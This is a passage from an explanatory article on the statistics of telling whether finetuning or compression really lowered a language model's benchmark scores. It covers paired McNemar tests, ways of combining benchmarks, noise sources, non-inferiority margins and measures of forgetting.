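Losses and gains nearly balanced in all four cases, and the overall score never fell. Scores on single benchmarks moved more. With the different software, for example, the IFEval instruction-following score dropped by 0.9 points, or five of 541 questions. An evaluator who treated every drop of half a point or more as damage would have raised a false alarm.

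The table shows the simple rerun and four compressed versions of the same model. The last three columns give p-values from three ways of combining the six benchmarks.

| Version | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | Drop in points | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8-bit parameters and calculations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
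| 8-bit parameters only | 577 | 549 | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 | 0.00093 | 0.00044 |
| 4-bit parameters | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | near 0 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

FP8 and KV-FP8 have almost the same flip rate, but only KV-FP8 shows a drop in accuracy, so an evaluator can't detect a drop from the flip rate alone. KV-FP8's drop is small, at 0.79 points, but it is about four times the paired standard error of 0.19 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, which would leave the result in doubt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pooled test detected a drop of just 0.29 points, with a p-value of 2.5%.

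One of the largest drops that Kübler and colleagues measured was probably not real damage. A 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, and every p-value was effectively zero. When they ran the 4-bit version in other software, the drop was much smaller, and they suspect a bug in the program they had used first.

These experiments tested compressed models, not finetuned ones. The coin-toss calculation applies to both, because it uses only the two sets of scores. Rounding can also flip answers in both cases, since it does so even when the model stays the same. The flip rates measured for compressed models probably don't apply to finetuned ones, because finetuning can change a model's answers far more than 8-bit compression does. More flips make a drop of a given size harder to detect. Finetuning also tends to change the length and format of answers, so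 its flips need more checking before anyone interprets them as lost ability.

Researchers have begun to apply the test to finetuned models. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses it to mark significant gains over an earlier training method. Some of these gains on GSM8K are only 0.4 points, or five or six questions out of 1,319. A net gain that small can be significant only if one model is right and the other wrong on no more than about a dozen questions, or 1% of the benchmark. That may be true, since the training used a very low learning rate, but it would mean fewer flips than the simple rerun produced across its six benchmarks. If papers published b and c along with the p-value, readers could check.

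### Combining several benchmarks

An evaluator who runs six benchmarks and tests each at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the benchmarks are independent. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single verdict.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks as if they were one large benchmark. It works best when finetuning causes a small loss on every benchmark. KV-FP8 is close to this case, since it lost accuracy on the three largest benchmarks. The pooled test gave it the lowest of the three p-values.

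The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. It then replaces every flip with a coin toss, finds the highest value again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these simulations in which the highest value is at least as large as the real one. This accounts for the evaluator having picked the worst of several results. The test works best when the damage is limited to one benchmark.

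Fisher's method calculates a separate p-value for each benchmark, adds up the logarithms of these p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If no accuracy has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are benchmarks. Several moderately low p-values can therefore add up to strong evidence. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, Fisher's method did fairly well at detecting both a loss spread evenly over all of them and a loss on only one, although the pooled test was more sensitive to the first and the largest-drop test to the second.

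The version with 8-bit parameters shows how much the choice of test can matter. Its 577 losses and 549 gains overall were nearly balanced, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 losses and only four gains. The pooled test did not detect a drop, while the other two gave p-values just over 1%. This could be a real loss in one area, but Kübler and colleagues made 17 such comparisons, so it would not be surprising if one gave this result by chance. They suggest raising an alarm if any of the three p-values falls below 5%, which could in theory triple the false alarm rate to 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower.

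The pooled test is particularly weak at detecting damage from finetuning because large benchmarks dominate it. MMLU-Pro supplied almost half of the questions, while IFEval, which tests instruction following, supplied only 2%. The 4-bit version had 50 losses and 29 gains on IFEval, which gives a p-value of about 1% for that benchmark alone. If its other scores had stayed the same, those 21 net losses would have lowered the pooled score by less than 0.1 points. In the *CapTrack* experiments, finetuning damaged instruction following in Llama models more than any other capability, so a pooled test made up mostly of exam questions could easily miss the damage.

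Pooling benchmarks can also let gains on one hide losses on another. After finetuning on maths, a model might give 200 more correct answers on a maths benchmark and 200 fewer on a reading benchmark, which the pooled test would count as no change. The best protection is to list the capabilities most at risk before finetuning and test each one separately, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

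### Noise from questions, answers and training

So far, the calculations have treated noise as a single quantity, but a before-and-after comparison has three sources of it.

The first source of noise is the choice of questions. Suppose that one model answers 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and that each would give the same answers if tested again. Wang points out that the second model still isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily have favoured the first. This noise wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about those 100 questions, but a claim about capability always covers more questions than the test contains.

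The second source of noise is the random sampling of answers. Pairing doesn't cancel it, because each model's answers vary independently. Wang found that in paired comparisons it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the question noise was only about a sixth of the answer noise. A before-and-after comparison should often resemble that case.

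Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the reduction for a test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. With K answers per question, the variance of the score is (1 + 2/K)/3 times what it is with one answer. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but adding more can't remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

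Sampling several answers per question reduces noise more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model. If the two models' chances of answering each question correctly have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formulas give a standard error of 4.6 points for the difference in their scores on a 198-question test with one answer per question, and 2.4 points with ten.

Counting these repeated answers as extra questions can make a drop look more significant than it is. Suppose someone runs the test with 12 losses and eight gains ten times using greedy decoding and gets identical answers each time. Pooling the runs gives 120 losses and 80 gains, which lowers the p-value from 25% to about 0.3% even though the extra runs add no information. The evaluator should instead average the answers to each question first, then compare the two models' averages.

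The coin-toss calculation doesn't work for averages such as 0.7 and 0.4, so Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. They take the difference between the two models' average scores on each question and randomly reverse the sign of some of the differences, as if the models had swapped places. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the p-value is roughly the share of repetitions in which the overall drop is at least as large as the real one. The same test works for partial-credit scores such as F1. When they compared two compressed models with the original on a text-overlap score, the permutation test gave much lower p-values than rounding each score to right or wrong.

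Greedy decoding removes answer noise with less compute than repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it unless users will also run the model that way. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Under greedy decoding, the model always gets a question right if that chance is above 50% and always gets it wrong if it is below. The total variance is the same as with one randomly sampled answer per question, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeated answers can't reduce it. Greedy decoding can also hide a loss, such as a fall in the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%.

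For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning, a better option is to use the probability it gives to the right letter as the score. This removes the answer noise and would show the fall from 90% to 60%.

### One finetuned model or a training recipe?

The third source of noise is the training run. Finetuning usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter. A number called the seed controls these choices, so running the same recipe with another seed produces a different model.

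*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes using single runs, then repeated one recipe with only the seed changed. The benchmark had 1,000 questions and a reported sampling error of ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so the researchers had been reporting differences too small for their method to measure.

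Other studies also find differences between seeds, though the size depends on what they measure. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had a variance of 18.22 across five finetuning seeds, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme result was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after finetuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Broad knowledge tests may be steadier. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), with three seeds per dataset, found that MMLU scores varied somewhat less than measures of cognitive bias. None of these figures is a safe estimate for another recipe and benchmark, so evaluators need to measure the variation themselves.

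McNemar's test can't detect this noise, because it compares one model before finetuning with one model after. Suppose a recipe causes no loss on average, but the true accuracy of the resulting models varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator finetunes one model and tests it on 5,000 questions, of which 10% flip. The paired standard error is 0.45 points, so any drop above about 0.7 points will be significant, and roughly 32% of training runs will show a drop that large. Adding questions would make the problem worse, since the test would detect smaller differences between runs.

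These results are valid evidence for deciding whether to release that particular model, because its accuracy did fall. They are misleading when a paper uses them to conclude that the recipe causes forgetting, or that one recipe causes less forgetting than another. For example, the FORM study's model clearly did worse on MMLU, but that result can't show how much another model would lose if someone repeated the training.

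Supporting a claim about a recipe takes several training runs, each with a different seed. Suppose five runs change a score by −2.6, −0.4, −1.9, +0.3 and −1.4 points. The average is −1.2, the standard deviation is 1.16, and the standard error of the average is 1.16/√5, or 0.52 points. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time) extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, from −2.6 to +0.2. The recipe probably does some harm, but its average effect is still uncertain after five runs.

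Even this interval is too narrow, because all five models answered the same questions. As Wang notes, repeating a test with new seeds doesn't measure the noise from the choice of questions. To include that noise, the evaluator can average each question's change over the five runs and calculate the paired standard error of those averages. If this standard error is 0.4 points, the combined standard error is √(0.52² + 0.4²), or 0.66 points. This estimate is slightly too large, because it counts some of the answer noise twice. Comparing two recipes requires repeated runs of both.

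### Questions that share a source

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that flips on different questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage or translations of one problem into many languages.

A reading test might have 100 passages with ten questions each. Suppose that after finetuning, the model goes from all right to all wrong on three passages, and from all wrong to all right on one. Counting questions gives 30 losses and ten gains, with a p-value of about 0.1%. Counting passages gives three losses and one gain, with a p-value of 31%. Real changes are rarely this concentrated, so the right p-value usually lies between the two.

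Clustered standard errors deal with the cases in between. For each passage, the evaluator subtracts the average change from each question's change and adds up the differences. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of questions. A passage's total is large when all its flips go the same way, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

Miller applied this correction to the scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, it almost doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. These figures are for single scores. The correction may be smaller in a paired comparison, because passages that are hard for both models cancel out, but it will still matter if finetuning affects some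 passages more than others.

The correction needs a reasonable number of sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem template by changing details such as the numbers. The standard deviation of the model's score across sets was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, another common way to allow for clusters, raised this only to 85%.

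Ten templates were too few to show how much templates vary, so Qiu estimated the variation from other questions. If each source supplies V problems whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error should be about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) times the ordinary one. With V = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.8, and widening the intervals by this factor brought their coverage close to the intended 95%. Evaluators who have compared earlier models on the same benchmark can similarly estimate ρ for changes in score.

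### How small is too small for the standard formulas?

Most error bars in this field rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends it for any test with many questions and considers more complicated methods unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that many important tests are small, partly because expert questions are expensive to write.

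The usual standard error formula can be misleading on small tests. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives a range from 84% to 100%. Paired comparisons have the same problem. If no score changes on a 30-question test, the paired standard error is also zero, although the true flip rate could be almost 10%.

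Bowyer and colleagues simulated many tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the questions, were also too narrow. For single scores, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the results. For paired comparisons on small tests, only the Bayesian intervals were reliable in their simulations.

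The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula works with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. They disagree mainly about whether to use one method for all tests. Bowyer and colleagues argue that their methods are as easy to use as the standard formula and do no worse on large tests, so evaluators needn't guess whether a test is large enough. This is a good argument when the interval is for a single score, because the Wilson interval takes no extra work.

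The case for the Bayesian method is weaker for before-and-after comparisons. The paired simulations drew the two models' accuracies independently, so one might be 20% and the other 90%. The Bayesian method starts from the same assumption, which is unrealistic for finetuning because a finetuned model's accuracy is usually close to the original's. In other simulations that didn't match its assumptions, the method was generally no worse than the standard formula. This is reassuring, but those simulations weren't designed around finetuning.

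The exact McNemar test avoids much of the dispute when the question is only whether accuracy fell. It doesn't use the bell curve, so its false alarm rate stays at or below 5% with any number of independent questions. But it gives no range for the size of the drop, and it will miss many real losses on a small benchmark. An evaluator with 50 questions could use it to check for a drop and a paired Bayesian interval to estimate the size. If the result depends on the Bayesian method's starting assumption, the benchmark has too few questions to support a firm conclusion.

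## When does a small or absent drop show that nothing was lost?

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions before and after finetuning. 21 answers change from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, so its score drops by one point. If the model had really lost five points, it would still do this well roughly one time in ten. Yet many papers would report "no significant drop", because the McNemar test gives a p-value of 44%.

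A high p-value means only that the test found too little evidence of a loss. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, standard statistics can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but they can show that any difference is too small to matter. Medical researchers have often claimed equivalence without showing this. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a test that had failed to find a difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

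### How large a drop could the test have missed?

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a real drop of a given size. If finetuning leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, the measured drop varies around zero with a paired standard error of about √(flip rate/N). Chance alone then produces a drop of more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level flags any drop larger than that.

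If the true drop is d, the measured drop varies around d instead. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. For the test to flag the loss 80% of the time, that point has to be at the threshold:

d = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(flip rate/N)

Solving for N gives the number of questions needed:

N ≈ 6.2 × flip rate/d²

If 20% of the answers change between right and wrong after finetuning, the test needs about 500 questions to detect a 5-point drop, 3,100 for 2 points and 12,400 for 1 point. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions.

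An evaluator with a fixed set of questions can use the first formula to find the minimum detectable drop, which is the smallest true drop the test would flag 80% of the time. The table gives this minimum in percentage points.

| Flip rate | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

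The 200-question test at the start of this section could reliably detect only drops of 7.9 points or more. It would miss a true 5-point loss slightly more than half the time, and a 2-point loss about five times in six. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version of the McNemar test has less power than the versions based on a bell curve. The exact version therefore needs somewhat more questions than the formula gives, about 40 more for a 5-point drop with 20% flips.

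Kübler and colleagues point out that nobody can say in general how many questions it takes to detect a given drop, because the flip rate is hard to know in advance. One solution is to estimate it by testing an early version of the finetuned model on a few hundred questions and counting the flips, without checking whether they are losses or gains.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) urged language researchers to do such calculations, warning that small test sets can detect only large differences. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports a minimum detectable difference for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of models. These range from 0.8 to 8.7 points, so a 3-point drop could be clear evidence of a loss on one benchmark and probably undetectable on another. Averaging several answers per question also lowers the minimum detectable difference. In one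 of Miller's examples, using ten answers instead of one reduced it from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the old one. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

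The CAP-IT trial, for example, compared lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic with the usual ones in children with pneumonia, using a margin of 8 points. The main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial met its standard. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the trial as context for its own choice of margin.

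For a finetuned model, the largest loss that the data leave plausible is:

upper bound = measured drop + 1.645 × √(flip rate/N)

For the 200-question test, the bound is 1 + 1.645 × 3.16, or 6.2 points. The evaluator could rule out a loss of 7 points but not one of 5. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls for a stricter confidence level, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the bound to 7.2 points.

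A non-inferiority test and the McNemar test check different things, so they can give any combination of results. The table uses a 2-point margin. Two rows show invented tests with 20% flips, and the other two show compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with bounds calculated from the standard errors that Kübler and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Measured drop | Upper bound | Significant drop? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
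|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 200 questions | 1.0 | 6.2 | No | No |
| Invented, 3,100 questions | 0.5 | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| KV-FP8, 25,282 questions | 0.79 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit parameters, 25,282 questions | 1.73 | 2.09 | Yes | No |

KV-FP8 made the model worse, but by less than 2 points. The 200-question test doesn't show whether the model got worse.

Many real comparisons are equally inconclusive. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. With a 2-point margin, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin set in advance.

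A few recent studies of language models have tested whether changes in score stay within a set margin. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings, using a variant of DPO and eight random seeds. The study tested three tasks with 160 questions each and set a margin of 5 points in either direction. To pass, a task needed two 90% intervals inside the margin, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between questions.

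Extracting details from a filing passed, with an average drop of 0.55 points, while choosing a category label failed, with a drop of 30 points. Writing structured commands for a search tool also failed, although its average drop of 3.52 points was inside the 5-point margin and could easily have been mistaken for "no meaningful loss". Its interval for training runs stayed inside the margin, but its interval for questions reached a loss of 5.31 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is probably real, and the study can't rule out that it exceeds 5 points.

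Failing a non-inferiority test does not prove harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of software agents, set a 10-point margin but had only 15 tasks. Four of its six variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper correctly attributes to the small sample. By contrast, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tested whether models kept their accuracy when another model challenged their answers, with a 5-point margin. The base model clearly failed, losing between 13.5 and 28.8 points. The trained model passed, with an interval from a 1.5-point loss to a 6.1-point gain.

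If finetuning causes no loss, a non-inferiority test needs 6.2 × flip rate/margin² questions to pass 80% of the time, the same formula as for detecting a drop. If there is a small true loss, the test needs more questions because the loss is closer to the margin. With 20% flips and a 2-point margin, it needs about 3,100 questions if the model has lost nothing and about 12,400 if the model has lost 1 point.

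Singh uses this formula to calculate how many questions each benchmark needs to show equivalence, such as 2,164 for MMLU at a 2-point margin. That is enough for evaluators who only want to rule out a capability loss. But showing equivalence also requires ruling out a 2-point gain, and with 2,164 questions, a model with no true change would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. The stricter formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* raises the requirement to about 3,000.

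Evaluators need more questions to claim that several capabilities survived than to claim that one did. The broader claim requires the model to pass every benchmark, so testing each at the 5% level doesn't raise the risk of a false claim. But an undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent benchmarks passes all six only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly twice as many questions on each benchmark.

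A non-inferiority test is also easier to pass when the benchmark is insensitive, because a real drop may not show up in the scores. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity" and warns that a non-inferiority result may be impossible to interpret without it. In the BoolQ comparison, for example, neither the original nor the compressed model beat a constant answer, yet with enough questions the compressed model would pass a non-inferiority test at any margin.

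Medical researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by adding a placebo group. Evaluators could similarly test a model known to be weaker, such as a smaller one from the same family. If the benchmark can't distinguish this weaker model from the model before finetuning, a small or absent drop after finetuning is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

### How to choose the margin

The European Medicines Agency describes two ways to justify a margin. The first is to require the new treatment to keep part of the old treatment's advantage over a placebo. If the old treatment beats a placebo by at least 10 points, a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of that advantage. The second is to base the margin on how large a loss would be acceptable to patients. The agency adds that preserving a fraction is not enough by itself, because losing 40% of a very effective treatment's benefit could be serious.

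A model that only guesses is the benchmark equivalent of the placebo, so the margin should be a small part of the headroom, meaning the original model's score above chance. In the FORM study, the original model had 51.5 points of headroom on MMLU, so a 2-point margin would have allowed a loss of about 4% of it. For a model that starts at 30% on a four-option test, a 6-point margin would be meaningless, because losing all its knowledge would lower its score by only 5 points.

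A margin can also be too wide when scores are near the top of the scale. In Yuan's command-writing task, the original model got 1.25% of the questions wrong, so a 5-point margin allowed five times as many errors. The measured error rate nearly quadrupled, to 4.8%. A company that runs these commands automatically might find that increase unacceptable even if the whole interval had been inside the margin.

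It is better to base the margin on the decision that depends on the result. If a developer could use a cheaper model that scores 4 points lower, a loss of 4 points would remove the reason for using the more expensive one, so the margin should be well below 4. Researchers may want to accept a larger loss because they expect the finetuning to make the model safer. The European Medicines Agency rejects the equivalent argument when researchers plan a clinical trial. The researchers must first demonstrate the other benefit separately, then weigh it against the loss.

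Critics object that any margin is arbitrary. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called the choice of how much benefit to preserve "subjective" in its comments on the US regulator's draft guidance. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of major medical journals, found that more than half of the articles didn't explain their margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that patients and doctors may disagree about which differences matter.

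Margins in language-model studies are no less arbitrary. Yuan describes the 5-point margin as "researcher judgment". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because that is the smallest margin its 2,000 questions can support, although it advises a smaller one where errors have serious consequences. The European Medicines Agency warns against such an "arbitrary achievable margin" and recommends admitting that the study is too small. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses whichever is larger, half the benefit of the method it compares against or twice the standard error of the starting model's score. The second option gives a noisier test a looser margin, which rewards researchers for using fewer questions.

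Leaving out the margin doesn't make a claim of "no loss" more objective, although the objection is right that no calculation can supply one. Without a margin, the claim allows any loss that the test was too small to detect, and nobody has considered whether that loss matters. It is best to publish the upper bound on the loss alongside the margin. If the bound is 1.8 points, a reader who can tolerate a loss of 2 points will accept the result, and one who can tolerate only 1 will not.

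Fixing the margin before seeing the results still matters, because a researcher who sees a bound of 4.8 points can find a reason to set the margin at 5. Ideally, outsiders can check when the margin was fixed. Yuan recorded the plan before running six of the eight seeds but published the record only afterwards, so readers cannot verify its dates.

### Why multiple choice needs more questions

Guessing makes a loss harder to detect in two ways. With four options, it shrinks the measured drop to three quarters of the true loss, which alone multiplies the number of questions needed by (4/3)², or about 1.8. It can also make more scores switch between right and wrong: if a model guesses afresh at the same four-option question before and after finetuning, its score switches 37.5% of the time.

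Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. After finetuning, it can no longer do so for 8% of all the questions, but it can for another 4%, a net loss of 4 points. It can only guess at the remaining 36%, both before and after finetuning. The table shows how many questions a test needs to detect this loss 80% of the time.

| Type of question | Measured drop | Flip rate | Questions needed |
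|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 4.0 points | 12% | 460 |
| Four options, same guess both times | 3.0 points | 9% | 620 |
| Ten options, new guess each time | 3.6 points | 17% | 820 |
| Four options, new guess each time | 3.0 points | 22.5% | 1,550 |

Four-option questions therefore need between 1.3 and 3.3 times as many questions as open-ended ones, depending on whether the model repeats its guesses.

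Compressed models seem to repeat most of the original model's guesses. On GPQA, which has four options per question, Singh found a typical accuracy of 37.3% and a flip rate of only 4.8%. If the compressed models had guessed afresh on every question they didn't know, about 30% of the scores would have flipped. Finetuning can change a model's preference for certain answer letters, so evaluators should plan for a flip rate above 4.8%.

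Because GPQA has a low flip rate, it needs only 749 questions to rule out a 2-point loss, compared with 2,164 for MMLU. Singh concludes that the flip rate, not difficulty or headroom, determines how many questions a test needs. This is true for a fixed margin in points, but 2 points is about 16% of the typical headroom on GPQA and only 8% on MMLU. Ruling out a loss of 8% of headroom on GPQA would take about 2,900 questions, more than MMLU needs.

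### Removing questions that rarely flip

A question that never flips between right and wrong can't affect the McNemar test, so running it wastes compute. To find such questions among the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times with slightly random answers. It got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time. Removing these should leave 6,428, but the paper reports 6,807 and uses that number in its percentages. One of the figures must be wrong, or the filter differed slightly from the description. The filtered test keeps between 53% and 57% of the questions.

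They then checked how many real flips the filter would have kept. It kept 2,116 of 2,472 (86%) for the 4-bit version of the model and 1,662 of 1,864 (89%) for KV-FP8. If the missing flips had the same mix of losses and gains as the rest, the filtered test would be as powerful as a test on a random 86% to 89% of the full benchmark, with little more than half the computation.

Filtering reduces the number of questions needed because it makes the drop larger, which outweighs the effect of the higher flip rate in the sample-size formula. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, with 20% flips and a 1-point drop, and all the flips are in one half. On that half alone, the flip rate is 40% and the drop is 2 points. The formula then requires 6,200 questions instead of 12,400, so testing on that half alone gives the same power as testing on the full benchmark.

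The filtered score no longer measures accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so readers can't compare it with published scores. A 1-point drop on the full benchmark becomes about 1.8 points on the 6,807 questions, so a 2-point margin has to increase to about 3.5. Multiplying the filtered drop by the share of questions kept gives the drop on the full benchmark, but only if losses and gains balance among the removed questions.

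That assumption is riskier for finetuning than for compression. The filter keeps questions on which small random changes affect the model's answer, and compression is a fairly similar disturbance. Finetuning could instead severely damage the model's knowledge of one subject, including facts that the original model got right ten times out of ten, and the filter would have removed the questions that test those facts. One remedy is to keep a random tenth of the removed questions and count each one ten times. The result is noisier, but it again estimates the score on the full benchmark.

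Filtering also requires ten initial runs of MMLU-Pro, or about 120,000 answers. Each later test saves between 5,200 and 5,600 answers, so filtering reduces the total only after more than 20 tests. It is useful for a developer who checks many versions of the same model, but a single before-and-after comparison should use all the questions.

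## What do average scores hide?

An average score can hide a loss if gains elsewhere cancel it, even when the test has plenty of questions. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA, a task about matching questions with answers. The model's average score on nine other benchmarks rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, but two of the nine scores fell by more than 11 points each. Those two were TriviaQA and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

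### Losses and gains within one benchmark

The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark. In one experiment, *Self-Preservation in Language Models* finetuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical examples and compared its answers before and after on 512 questions from each of four other benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. The average score rose by 0.05 points, or one question in 2,000, although the model now got about 73 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before.

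Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same comparison between 13 published reasoning models and the models their developers started from. Still-1.5B scored 48.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and its starting model scored 48.3%, yet 8.6% of the questions went from right to wrong. Large improvements can hide losses too. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 14 points higher than its starting model on the same benchmark, with 23.3% of the questions going from wrong to right and 9.2% from right to wrong.

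Whether such losses matter depends on the user. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026) that facts are not interchangeable, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. That is right for anyone who relies on particular answers, but a model that loses 73 correct answers and gains 74 is about as useful as before to someone whose questions are as varied as the benchmark's.

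Noise also produces balanced losses and gains, so it is hard to know whether the losses are real. When Kübler and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits, 8.7% of the scores flipped but the average didn't change. The 7.2% of answers that flipped in the medical experiment could mean that the model lost some knowledge and gained some, or they could be the same kind of noise.

Sampling several answers to each question can separate a real loss from chance variation. Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to each question from the model before finetuning and ten after. If the model's chance of getting a question right hasn't changed, the probability of at least nine right answers before and no more than one after is at most about one in 9,000. On a 1,000-question test, even a few such questions would therefore be good evidence that the finetuned model can no longer answer them under that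 prompt.

Guessing also adds flips on multiple-choice tests. Across the 13 models that Li and colleagues compared, loss flips average 7.8% of questions on OlympiadBench and 6.0% on MATH-500, which are both open-ended, but 14.8% on GPQA, which has four options per question. Several of the starting models scored 32.8% on GPQA. If a model with that score guesses afresh each time, the know-or-guess model predicts loss flips on about 17% of questions even with no change in knowledge. The GPQA figures are therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and they raise the overall average from about 7% to the 9.5% the paper reports.

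### Forgetting and backward transfer at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues tried to measure how much models forget at each stage of development after removing the effect of guessing. They define forgetting as the share of all questions with a loss flip, and backward transfer as the share with a gain flip. They compared nearly 30 published models with the earlier versions their developers had trained them from. They give the number of benchmarks as 12 in the main text but list 18 in the appendix, and the benchmarks together cover close to 100 subject areas. The models answered each dataset at least three times, with some randomness, and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

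The table summarises the results, adjusted for guessing. Forgetting is low if it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate if it affects 10% to 20%, and high if it affects more than 20%. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Stage | Examples | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate, higher for the maths models | Low |
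| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | Moderate, largest in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Large in maths and logic |
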